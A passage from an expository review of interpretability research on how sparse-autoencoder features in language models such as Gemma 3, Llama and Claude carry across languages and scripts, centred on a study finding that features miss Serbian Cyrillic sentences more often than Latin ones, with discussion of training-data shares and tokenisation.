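$$m_\ell(v) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i,s) \text{ in } P_\ell \text{ with } a_i(s_v) = 0}{\text{number of pairs in } P_\ell}$$

Each pool contains between 1,072 and 2,236 pairs. The next table gives the miss rates as percentages, with 95% confidence intervals for the ratio between the scripts.

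| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic-to-Latin ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 1.02 (0.91–1.12) |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 1.11 (1.01–1.20) |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 1.35 (1.23–1.48) |

At layer 53, features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases and 30.1% of Serbian sentences, averaged over the two scripts, which is the source of Karne's headline figure of four times as many misses. They missed Serbian about twice as often as Russian. At layer 16, the features missed the two Serbian scripts equally often, but by layer 53 they missed Cyrillic about a third more often than Latin.

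Even so, the features fired on about two in three Serbian Cyrillic sentences at layer 53, compared with only about 4–6% of unrelated sentences. The living-room feature did much worse in French, with a miss rate of roughly 72% by the estimate above. This difference is to be expected, because Karne had already excluded features that work only in English.

The gap between the scripts held up in several checks. With Gemini's labels, the ratio at layer 53 was 1.36. Miss rates on Serbian paraphrases were within about three points of those on the professional translations, so odd wording in the translations is unlikely to explain the gap. When Karne pooled the four layers, the features missed Cyrillic 14% to 23% more often in every group of topics.

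Smaller models did worse in Serbian. Using Gemini's labels at the deepest layer Karne tested in each model, the average Serbian miss rate was 26% for the 27B model, 33% for the 12B and 54% for the 1B. For English paraphrases, it stayed between 6% and 10%. A smaller model may have less capacity for languages it rarely saw in training, but each model also has its own dictionaries, and the smaller models' dictionaries could be worse.

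Each layer has its own dictionary, and the features in the pool at layer 16 are not those at layer 53, so the decline in Serbian down the table does not show a single feature becoming less reliable. Early features are also less selective. At layer 16 they fired on about 22% of unrelated sentences, so some of their apparent successes in Serbian may have had little to do with the content.

### A feature labelled "mice"

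Claude labeled feature 4430 at layer 40 "mice", and Gemini labeled it "animals in studies". One test sentence quotes a researcher whose four-month-old mice are no longer diabetic. The feature fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions. When Karne gave the model the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic, the feature's activation was zero.

Someone who looked this feature up on Neuronpedia would have no reason to suspect a problem, because the label fits the sentence and the feature's strongest examples would probably confirm it. The labelling model's input never includes passages on which the feature should have fired but didn't, and the passages it does include may be mostly English. Neuronpedia lists 24,576 passages from the Pile, a largely English collection, as the source of examples for one feature in an older Gemma 2 dictionary. Karne suggests drawing the examples from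 several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to the same content, but has not tested either idea.

Many of the misses are less clear than the one with the mice. Karne inspected 60 of them by hand, each from a different feature. The label described the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%, and clearly present in 42%. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The label gives little reason to expect the feature to fire on this sentence in any language, but it fired on the English and Russian versions.

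Karne reasonably treats both kinds of case as failures of the label, but they would cause different problems for a monitor. With the "mice" feature, a monitor would overlook a sentence about mice in Serbian Cyrillic. With the other feature, it would raise false alarms about emergencies in English and Russian and correctly raise none in Serbian Cyrillic. The 30.1% miss rate is therefore not the share of labelled content that a monitor would overlook in Serbian. Estimating that share would also require checking the sentences on which the features did fire. Karne alone judged the 60 cases, and could see which script each feature had missed.

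The difference between the scripts doesn't depend on the labels being right. When Karne skipped the sorting step and kept every feature that fired on the English and Russian texts, the ratios barely changed. So the features themselves respond less reliably to Cyrillic, which their labels don't indicate.

### Choosing features by English and Russian

Karne describes the Serbian miss rates as conservative, since features that had never worked across languages would presumably do worse. That seems right for the Serbian rates alone, but the selection exaggerates the gap between Serbian and the other two languages. Every feature in the pool had already fired on one English and one Russian wording of the sentence, and none had to fire on a Serbian one.

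An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that every feature has an 80% chance of covering any given language, independently of the others. It fires on 95% of the sentences it should in languages it covers and never fires in other languages, so no language is harder than another. If we keep only the features that fire on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence, they all cover both languages and miss 5% of new English or Russian wordings. But only 80% of them cover Serbian, so they miss $1 - 0.8 \times 0.95 = 24\%$ of Serbian wordings.

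That gap is nearly as large as the one Karne found at layer 53, and it comes entirely from how the features were selected. Real features probably aren't like this, and Serbian may well be harder for the model, but the fourfold difference can't show how much harder. A useful check would be to select features that fire on English and Serbian, then count how often they miss Russian. If they missed Russian as often as Karne's features missed Serbian, the selection would explain most of the gap.

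The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, since Karne selected the features using English and Russian text, one in Latin script and the other in Cyrillic. Any advantage would probably go to Cyrillic, because Russian is much closer to Serbian than English is. The features still missed Serbian more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script, which makes this the most convincing result in the study.

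English and Russian can also be compared almost fairly, because in each language Karne selected features on one wording and tested them on another. At layer 53, the features missed Russian about twice as often as English. Part of this difference may come from the texts. A professional translated the Russian originals from English, while Claude translated the Russian paraphrases from reworded English, so the two Russian wordings could differ more than the two English ones.

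### The last token and replacement features

Karne read the features only at the last token, which in sentences like these is usually a full stop. In the sentence about diabetic mice, the word "mice" comes well before the end, so the feature can fire on the full stop only if the model carries that information forward. The feature may have fired on the Cyrillic word for mice but not on the full stop. If so, the model recognised the word, but the information was too weak at the end of the sentence to activate the feature.

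Karne also tried averaging each feature over all tokens and taking its highest value, but only the last token cleanly separated related from unrelated texts. Karne compared these methods on the overlap between sets of features, not on miss rates. A monitor that reads every token, as Gallifant and colleagues' toxicity classifiers did, might miss less Serbian content than Karne's figures suggest, but it might also raise more false alarms.

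Another possibility is that in many of the misses the feature was just under its threshold. At layer 31, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 12% of active features were within 10% of theirs. A typical active feature would therefore have to lose about 40% of its strength to become inactive, so tiny fluctuations are unlikely to explain most of the misses. These figures don't include how far below their thresholds the inactive features were, so they can't be used to tell a weak response from none at all.

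Karne suggests that a different feature may also fire in place of the missing one, perhaps a more general feature, such as one for animals where the "mice" feature fails. The main study didn't examine which features fired instead, but the pilot gives some indirect evidence. In Gemma 3 27B, Karne found that a Serbian sentence and its paraphrase in the same script had an overlap of about 0.50, compared with 0.21 for unrelated Serbian sentences. The difference of 0.29 was almost the same in both scripts, and in English it was 0.28.

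Paraphrases in Serbian look no more like unrelated sentences than paraphrases in English do, as they should if the dictionary captures most Serbian content. The active features therefore seem to follow meaning about as well within Serbian as within English, even if some of the features differ. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the pilot used only 30 sentences and a larger dictionary of about 65,000 features. Dense probes trained on the same texts would be a more direct test.

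If there is a replacement feature, the model may understand the Cyrillic sentence perfectly well. But as with a possible French feature for living rooms, the replacement wouldn't help someone who doesn't know about it.

### How much Serbian text is on the web

Averaged over the four layers, the miss rates were 10.1% for English, 15.3% for Russian, 22.2% for Serbian Latin and 26.1% for Serbian Cyrillic. Karne points out that the miss rate rises as the amount of text the model probably saw in training falls. English is the main language of roughly 40–45% of the pages in recent snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Russian accounts for 6–7% and Serbian for 0.2–0.27%. Karne uses an estimate that 70% of Serbian text is in Latin script and 30% in Cyrillic.

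That last estimate is weak. It comes from RNIDS's *Cyrbusters panel debate held* (2016), a report by Serbia's internet domain registry on a public discussion about Cyrillic. The report gives 70:30 as the ratio "in the Serbian market" without citing a source or explaining what was counted. In the pilot, Karne assumed that Serbian speakers use the two scripts about equally, so both would be well represented in training data. If that were true, the amount of text could not explain why features miss Cyrillic more often.

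The figure for Serbian as a whole is also uncertain, because Common Crawl identifies languages automatically, with Compact Language Detector 2, and Serbian is hard to tell apart from Bosnian, Croatian and Montenegrin, whose speakers can all understand one another. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) note that two large web collections contain considerably more Bosnian than Serbian, although Serbian has more speakers. They suspect language identification errors. RNIDS describes a similar problem on social networks, which often misidentify Latin-script Serbian as Croatian or Bosnian.

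These mistakes would probably strengthen Karne's explanation, because the text missing from the Serbian count is mostly in Latin script. A model can also learn from text in the neighbouring languages, however it is labelled. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues built a collection by crawling national web domains and using a classifier made for these four languages. It contains 3.7 billion words of Serbian, 3.0 billion of Croatian and 1.0 billion of Bosnian. If 70% of the Serbian and all of the Croatian and Bosnian is in Latin script, the model would have about 6.6 billion words to learn from in Latin and 1.1 billion in Cyrillic, a ratio of about 6 to 1 instead of 7 to 3. This calculation is rough and still depends on the unsourced 70% estimate. None of these numbers describes the text that Google used to train Gemma 3.

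Serbian Cyrillic and Latin text may differ in content as well as quantity. RNIDS's *Cyribusters 2 dispels excuses for not using Cyrillic script* explains that Serbia's constitution makes Cyrillic the official script. Laws and government documents may therefore make up more of the Cyrillic text. Features still missed Cyrillic 21% more often than Latin on politics and law, where they might be expected to handle Cyrillic best. This was one of the larger gaps, though the differences between topics are within the margin of error.

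Many people also type Serbian Latin without its accents, writing "s" for "š". Karne's transliterated sentences keep the accents, so they differ from some of the Latin text on the web. That should make the Latin sentences slightly harder for the model and the gap between the scripts smaller than we would expect from the amount of text in each.

Tokenisation could also contribute to the gap, because the Cyrillic version of a sentence takes about 14% more tokens than the Latin one. Karne found that this difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two scripts. But that calculation averaged overlap over all layers, whereas the gap in miss rates is largest in the late layers.

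## Features shared across languages and features tied to one

At layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B, the features in Karne's test missed about 30% of Serbian sentences. Other researchers have found features that work in many languages, including unrelated languages with different alphabets. The researchers looked at different kinds of features and meant different things by "shared", so these results conflict less than they seem to.

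### Grammar in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features that respond to grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense. They compared two models of the same size: Llama 3 8B, which was trained on text that was over 90% English, and Aya 23 8B, which was designed for 23 languages. They trained a dictionary for the middle layer of each model on 250 million tokens from the Pile, which is largely English.

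To find the features for a concept, they used Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences in which each word carries a description of its grammar. For each concept in each language, they trained a dense probe on the sum of the activation vectors over all tokens in a sentence. They then estimated how much each feature contributes to the probe's score $m$:

$$\text{effect of feature } i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\left(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

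The first factor is how strongly the score responds to a small change in the feature. The second is the difference between the feature's activation on a reference text without the concept and on the text with it. This method, called attribution patching, gives an estimate for every feature at once, without rerunning the model for each one. Brinkmann and colleagues used a slower, more accurate version.

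They compared the 32 most influential features for each concept across languages. The Jaccard overlap reached 50% for some concepts, which means two languages shared about 21 of the 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in Llama and Aya for most concepts, so a model can apparently learn shared grammatical features even when nearly all its training text is in English.

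Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features and measured how well the probes still worked. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. In Llama, removing all the multilingual features lowered the probes' average performance to 61%, which they describe as near chance. This result alone is weak evidence of wide sharing, because two languages is a low bar. But performance still fell to 64% when they removed only the quarter of these features that mattered in the most languages, so the probes relied mostly on a small, widely shared group.

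A probe can rely on a feature that the model does not use, so they also tested whether the features affect translation. They had the model translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they held a single feature at a multiple of its highest normal activation. Holding a past-tense feature this way, for example, should put the translation of a present-tense sentence in the past tense. They tried 64 examples in each setting and used the probes to judge whether the grammar had changed.

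Adjusting one feature was often enough to change the targeted grammatical concept and rarely altered others, but it often failed for some concepts. The researchers had to tune the strength of the adjustment for each concept and language, and some translations of more natural sentences failed. The experiment shows that the same feature can influence grammar in several languages, but not that it works equally well in all of them.

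### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of a model's MLP layers, letting researchers link features across layers. Theirs had 30 million features. For each prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others and pruned the graph to the most important ones.

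The three graphs share the same basic structure. Features for small size fire on the word "small", "petit" or "小". At the last token, features for opposites fire, and the two groups together activate features for largeness. In parallel, other features detect the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark and make the model answer in that language.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by swapping groups of features:

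- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in all three languages.
- They replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that detect one language with those for another, and the answer came out in the new language.

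The first two swaps are good evidence of sharing, because features found in English had the same effect in French and Chinese. However, the synonym features had to be unnaturally strong to change the answer. In every language, the answer changed at about four times their activation in the original prompt, and the researchers set them to six times.

The individual features varied more across the three prompts than the outline did. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, and only 10 were important enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

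This is also one hand-picked example. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not that they are typical. For a broader test, they had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, and recorded which features fired anywhere in each version. They then compared the Jaccard overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

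Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were more often shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that its proportion of shared features was more than twice the smaller model's. Karne likewise found fewer misses in larger Gemma models.

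Despite this sharing, English has a special position. The features for largeness connect more strongly and directly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. Those equivalents depend more on extra features for producing a word in a given language. The feature for an English quotation mark acts indirectly, by suppressing features that would push the answer away from English. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model's middle layers are multilingual but English is the default output.

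Qian and Scherrer found a similar default in three other models. In Gemma 3 4B, the push towards English appears at layers 15 and 16, before the content of the sentence, and the choice of another language comes only around layer 24. The push doesn't depend on content. At layer 16, a vector from a successful translation into English had the same effect whether it came from the same sentence or an unrelated one.

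### How to find a language-specific feature

The features that told Claude it was reading French are an example of *language-specific features*, whose firing is concentrated in one language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched for such features with a rule based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. For each feature, let $p_k$ be the share of tokens in language $k$ on which it fires. Dividing by the total over all $L$ languages turns these rates into proportions, and the entropy of the proportions is

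$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} p_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{L} q_k \ln q_k$$

$H$ is zero if a feature fires in only one language and reaches its maximum, $\ln L$, if the feature fires equally often in all $L$ languages.

To qualify, a low-entropy feature must also fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the example texts in at least one language. It then belongs to every language in which its firing rate is at least half of its highest rate. If only one language meets that threshold, the feature is language-specific.

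This example uses four languages and invented firing rates. The first three features fire in nearly every text of their main language.

| Feature | English | French | German | Russian | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French articles | 1% | 36% | 2% | 1% | 0.43 | specific to French |
| Words in Latin script | 15% | 20% | 15% | 0% | 1.09 | shared by three languages |
| Ends of phrases | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.39 | shared by all four |
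| The phrase "living room" | 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | rejected as too rare |

For the French-article feature, the rates add up to 40%, so the proportions are 0.025, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.025, which gives an entropy of 0.43. The living-room feature has the lowest possible entropy, but the rule rejects it because few sentences mention a living room. The rule is good at finding features for a language itself, including its common words and endings. It can't find a feature for a rare concept that activates only in English, so the number of language-specific features it finds can't be used to estimate how many concept features fail to activate in other languages.

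Andrylie and colleagues applied the rule to Llama 3.2 1B with 15 languages. Out of about two million features, they found 540 specific to one language and 503 shared by several. The language-specific features were mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle ones. This matches Lindsey and colleagues' results for the late layers but not for the earliest layers, which were highly language-specific in Claude. The two studies used different tools and filters, so this discrepancy may not reflect a difference between the models.

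Andrylie and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 label the 540 features from each feature's strongest examples, and scored the labels in the same way as Paulo and colleagues. Predictions based on the labels that a feature would fire were right 85% of the time, but they caught only 64% of the cases in which a feature did fire. Andrylie and colleagues attribute the missed cases to the strongest examples, which tend to come from one or a few languages. They found one "Turkish" feature that also fired on verb endings in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" one that was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words.

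### English has few features of its own

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found that English has fewer language-specific features than the other languages they examined. Their method needs only about 100 sentences in one language. It collects the features that fire in every sentence. Many of these respond to punctuation or spaces and would fire in any language, so the researchers also run random token sequences through the model and discard every feature that fires on all of them.

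On Llama 3.1 8B, this usually left fewer than five features per language. For Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, the top feature was strongly active in its own language and almost inactive in the others. The top English feature barely fired even on English. When Wong and colleagues removed a language's top two features at each layer, the model became much worse at predicting text in that language but hardly changed in the others. The exception was English, where removing the features had almost no effect.

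The proposed explanation is that the model's general concepts are entangled with English. The information that a text is in English is then spread over many features for other things, so a feature that means only "this is English" is hard for a dictionary to isolate. In support of this, the features not tied to any language were somewhat more active on English text than on text in other languages.

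The method could contribute to the result. Many entries in Llama's vocabulary are English words or pieces of them, so random sequences contain a lot of English, and the filter may discard English features along with the general ones. But Andrylie and colleagues, who didn't use random sequences, also found that English was an exception and that changing its features might do little to the model's predictions. They suspect English features are narrower and fire less often because English dominates the training text of both the model and the dictionary. One of their English features responded to conversation and storytelling, and another to formal and factual writing.

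Under both explanations, a feature's dependence on English is hard to spot. A French feature stands out because it fires on French and little else, but a concept feature that works best in English looks like any other concept feature until someone tests it on a translation.

### Turning off a French feature

Language-specific features strongly influence which language a model writes. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) describes experiments on two Gemma models with Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French. Changing a single feature at one layer switched the output to the intended language in up to 90% of cases.

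A model that can no longer write a language may still understand it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French, but its comprehension of French and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, stayed intact. The paper concludes that such interventions change a model's output tendencies without removing its knowledge.

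This fits the circuit in Claude, where one set of features worked out the meaning of the answer and another chose its language. It also makes the loss of a French-language feature poor evidence that a model can't understand French. The result doesn't extend to features for concepts, because nobody in this experiment suppressed one, such as a feature for living rooms, and checked whether the model could still answer questions about that concept.

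Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed the opposite mismatch, where some features had a large effect on their grammar probes but little effect on the text the model wrote. They suspect that representing a concept and using it to generate text are partly separate.

### The same language in Latin letters

Some features that appear to belong to a language may belong to its script instead. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this by romanising FLORES+ sentences (converting them automatically into Latin letters) from languages such as Hindi, Chinese and Russian. They applied the entropy rule separately to the original and romanised versions and compared the resulting features.

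Most of the features active on Hindi text change when it is written in Latin letters, so they don't appear to represent Hindi as a language. Across the languages, the Jaccard overlap between features for the native-script and romanised versions was typically below 0.3. The overlap between romanised Hindi and English features was close to zero, so the model doesn't treat romanised Hindi as a kind of English. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set of features.

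Scrambling the word order mattered less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the overlap between normal and scrambled sentences was often above 0.7. The features therefore seem to depend much more on letters and tokens than on sentence structure.

Yet Karne found an overlap of 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts. The results probably differ mainly because Karne compared all the features active on a sentence, including those for its subject, whereas Verma and colleagues compared only features associated with a language. We would expect those features to change most with the script. Another difference is that Latin script is a normal way to write Serbian, and the model's training data contains plenty of it. Automatically romanised Hindi, by contrast, may look odd even to people who regularly type Hindi in Latin letters.

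The selection rule probably exaggerates the split, too. A feature that fires on 11% of tokens in the original script and 9% in the romanised version passes the 10% cut-off only in the original script, so it counts as completely different even though its firing rate hardly changed.

The low overlap persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, though they could translate romanised text reasonably well. As with the French feature, the model could still understand the text after a large change in its language-specific features. Verma and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict properties of a language such as its family, syntax and sounds. The features and neurons that stayed the same after romanisation were the most useful for these predictions, so some of the model's information about a language doesn't depend on its script.

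### A model designed for over 70 languages

The studies so far compared selected features, while Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* covers a whole dictionary. Tiny Aya is a 3.35-billion-parameter model designed for more than 70 languages, with a general version and three regional ones. The researchers trained a dictionary of 16,384 features for each version at layer 28 of 36, using a balanced mix of text in 61 languages. They then ran about 1,000 parallel sentences in each language through the models.

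They sorted the features by how often each one fired in each language. In the general version, the result was:

| Type of feature | How the researchers defined it | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | firing spread widely across scripts | 12,504 | 76% |
| Script-specific | at least half of its firing in one script | 975 | 6% |
| Language-specific | at least 60% of its firing in one language | 226 | 1.4% |
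| Mixed | everything else | 2,640 | 16% |

The regional versions had almost the same proportions. This might mean that regional training adds few new features, but the researchers point out that separately trained dictionaries can't show whether this is true, because feature 500 in one doesn't correspond to feature 500 in another.

Languages differed greatly in how many features fired at once. An average token activated about 90 features in Gujarati, 143 in English and 218 in Yoruba. The two highest counts were 398 in Welsh and 645 in Irish. Tokenisation doesn't explain the general pattern, because the languages the tokeniser splits most finely, such as Gujarati, had some of the lowest counts. The Irish count also stayed high when the researchers measured features per character instead of per token. They don't know what causes the differences. A high count could mean that the model represents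 a language in more detail, or only that the dictionary needs many weak features to reconstruct the model's activations for that language.

These differences badly distorted the first count of language-specific features, in which 752 of the 941 features belonged to Irish. Because so many features fire on each Irish token, a feature can fire mostly on Irish without being specific to it. The researchers corrected for this by giving every language the same total amount of firing before comparing rates.

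An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a feature fires on 6% of tokens in Irish and on 1% in each of four other languages. Irish accounts for 6 out of 10 firings, or 60%, which is just enough to make the feature Irish-specific. Now divide each rate by the number of features active per token, 645 for Irish and, say, 143 for each of the others. The share for Irish becomes

$$\frac{6/645}{6/645 + 4 \times 1/143} \approx 0.25$$

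and the feature no longer qualifies. After the real correction, 226 language-specific features remained, 93 of them Irish. Of the 61 languages, 40 had at most one. The few that remain are therefore a poor basis for comparing languages.

The 76% figure also needs some care. The researchers note that their dictionary activates about 140 features per token, although they trained it to use 64, so some weak features fire almost everywhere and count as universal. They are more confident that most features are shared than they are in the exact percentage. They also trained the dictionary on text balanced across languages, which makes this a favourable case. A dictionary trained mainly on English could give a different result.

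The researchers also checked whether the Thai features can be used to detect wrong answers in Thai. They collected 30 answers to open-ended requests. In one, written in perfect Thai, the model described Ayutthaya, the former royal capital of Thailand, as an Indian television actress. A language model scored the answers for quality, and the researchers compared the scores with how active the Thai features were.

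The correlation was 0.05. The features fired just as strongly on invented answers as on good ones, and at about the same level as on Thai written by people. Their activation dropped only for the one answer that switched out of Thai. With 30 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.31 to 0.41, so the test rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. The set of active features did become less varied when the model repeated itself, with a correlation of −0.41, but this only detects repetition, so it can miss false answers that are fluent and varied.

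### How sharing and misses can both be common

Part of the apparent conflict comes from the measures. An overlap of 0.5 sounds like wide sharing, but it leaves many features without a match. Suppose two texts activate $n$ features each and have $k$ of them in common. Then the Jaccard overlap is $J = k/(2n - k)$, and the share of the first text's features that are missing from the second is

$$1 - \frac{k}{n} = \frac{1 - J}{1 + J}$$

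For an overlap of 0.5, that is one third. Likewise, the grammar lists with the highest overlap in Brinkmann and colleagues' study still differ in about a third of their features. This isn't a miss rate, because a feature missing from a list may still be active but less influential there. But high overlap and frequent misses can clearly occur together.

An average can also hide large differences between features. Suppose 22 features fire on an English sentence. Fourteen are broad and also fire on 95% of its translations, while the other 8 are for specific concepts and fire on 45%. On average, the features miss 23% of translations, but the specific ones miss 55%. Someone who wants to monitor a model for a particular subject will probably choose one of the specific features. Karne's test avoided part of this problem by leaving out features about spelling and formatting, but it still averaged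 over broad and narrow topics.

Cohere Labs' definition of "universal" is even more lenient, because it depends only on how often a feature fires in each language. Suppose a feature should fire on 1% of tokens in both Latin and Cyrillic text but misses 35% of the cases in Cyrillic, about the rate Karne measured for Serbian Cyrillic at layer 53. It then fires on 1% of Latin tokens and 0.65% of Cyrillic tokens. The entropy across the two scripts is 97% of its maximum, so the feature looks almost perfectly shared. Cohere Labs set the cut-off at 0.70. If that is a fraction of the maximum, the feature could miss about three quarters of the Cyrillic cases and still count as universal.

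Firing rates also don't show which sentences a feature fires on. A feature could be active on 1% of tokens in both scripts but respond to mice in one and to something else in the other. Only comparing the same sentences in both scripts, as Karne does, would detect this.

Lindsey and colleagues compared translations and counted a feature if it fired anywhere in a paragraph. Karne counted a feature only if it fired on the last token of a sentence, so a feature that fires on the word "mice" but not on the full stop would count as shared by the first standard but not by the second.

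Depth in the network also accounts for some of the difference. Brinkmann and colleagues studied a middle layer, and Lindsey and colleagues found that features were shared most in Claude's middle layers. Karne's highest miss rates come from layer 53 of 62, where the model is closer to producing words in a particular language.

Depth can't explain the living-room feature, however. It comes from layer 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, about as far into the network as the grammar features that carried over well in Llama. The kind of concept probably matters more here. Nearly every sentence has a tense or a plural, so even a little French text gives a model and a dictionary thousands of examples to learn that the French past tense resembles the English one. The same amount of text may mention a living room only a few times.

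## Causes in the model: training data, tokenisation and weak late-layer features

Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) on about two trillion tokens. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that 89.7% of them were English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. With about 500 times as much English as German, the model had far fewer chances to learn German words for uncommon things. If the model represents a living room only weakly when processing German text, a feature for living rooms may not activate, however good the feature dictionary is.

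### Language shares in training data

Llama 2's training-data figures are old, and comparable figures for newer models are hard to find. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) set out to rank up to 12 models by how multilingual they are. The training mixtures were not fully available, so they used substitutes, such as each model's accuracy on questions in many languages.

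EuroLLM, a family of open models for mainly European languages, is an exception. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, give these approximate shares for the version with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Language | Share of training data |
|---|---|
| English | 50% for the first 3.6 trillion tokens, then 32.5% for the last 0.4 trillion |
| Spanish, French | 6% each |
| Chinese | 3–4% |
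| Russian, Polish | 2–3% each |
| Estonian, Finnish | 1% each |

A language's share of the training data can be misleading when models were trained on different amounts of text. Estonian made up one per cent of EuroLLM's 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 36 billion, which is roughly ten times the amount of German in Llama 2's training data.

Körner and colleagues tested how well EuroLLM translates single words, using 26 snapshots saved during training. Accuracy rose with a language's share of the data. Welsh, Swahili and Cantonese were not in the data. The model mostly failed on Welsh and Swahili but translated Cantonese fairly well, probably because it resembles Mandarin. Text in similar languages can help a model with a language, as with Serbian and its neighbours.

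Researchers also checked whether languages share representations of concepts. In one example, the model is asked to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. When the researchers replace its activations at that word with an average from prompts in other languages about mills, the model writes "moulin", French for "mill". For this to work, the average must carry the concept without tying it to a language, and the model must be able to turn it into French.

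Körner and colleagues found that such swaps worked from early in training. The benefit was largest when the output was in English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian. It also depended on the word. The model got the most frequent words right early on, but made more mistakes with rarer ones and almost never produced some of them. This would be expected if a model first learns to share common concepts across languages and has too little text to do the same for rarer ones, such as a living room.

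Translation into and out of the smaller languages improved in the last tenth of training. The researchers suspect that new parallel text helped, because it linked many languages directly instead of pairing each with English. But the share of high-quality text, such as books and Wikipedia, rose from 9% to 34% at the same time, and the share of English fell, so any of these changes could have caused the improvement.

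### Words split into fragments

A model's tokeniser splits text into the pieces, called tokens, that the model receives. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. After many thousands of merges, common words are single tokens and rarer ones remain in pieces. If the tokeniser is trained on mostly English text, most of the merges form English words or parts of them.

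The example below compares "He inspected the radar" with the same sentence in Arabic, "tafaqad al-radar", written here in Latin letters. The English split is typical. The Arabic splits come from a tokeniser that one research team built for a set of small multilingual models.

| Language | Tokens | Words | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | He / inspect / ed / the / radar | 4 | 1.25 |
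| Arabic | taf / qad / al-r / ad / ar | 2 | 2.5 |

Both sentences take five tokens, so the token count alone shows no disadvantage for Arabic. In English, though, "radar" has its own embedding, so the vector at that position represents radar even before the first layer. In Arabic, the tokeniser joins "al-" ("the") to the first letter of the noun and splits the rest in two. None of these three pieces means anything by itself, and "ar" could be the end of many words.

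The early layers then have to rebuild the word. At the position of "ar", attention has to bring in information from "al-r" and "ad", and the MLP has to recognise the combination. The vector at "ar" represents radar only after both steps. The team places this work in the first four layers, which is a third of a twelve-layer model. Until the work is finished, the signal for radar will be weak or absent.

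The team's tokeniser averaged 1.97 tokens per word in Arabic and 1.53 in English. Arabic scored 0.10 and English 0.42 on a scale of how well token boundaries match the meaningful parts of words. The team counted 89% of Arabic tokens as meaningless fragments, compared with 58% of English tokens.

This was a favourable case for Arabic, because the team had trained the tokeniser on equal amounts of text in five languages. When the team compared it with single-language tokenisers, every language had a ratio between 0.96 and 1.06, which suggests that each got a fair share of the vocabulary. The team therefore blames the structure of Arabic, which attaches articles, prepositions and pronouns to its words. The same stem then appears in many strings, each too rare to get its own token.

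Ordinary tokenisers often split words into more tokens in other languages than in English. For their experiments on Llama 2, Wendler and colleagues chose words that are a single token in English. Only 55% of the French equivalents were single tokens, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so newer models with larger vocabularies may split fewer of these words.

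How much this contributes to silent features is uncertain. In Karne's test, the extra tokens in Serbian Cyrillic explained very little of the variation in overlap between the scripts. But the scripts differed little in token count, and as the radar example shows, tokenisation can do damage that a token count doesn't measure.

### Models trained with and without English

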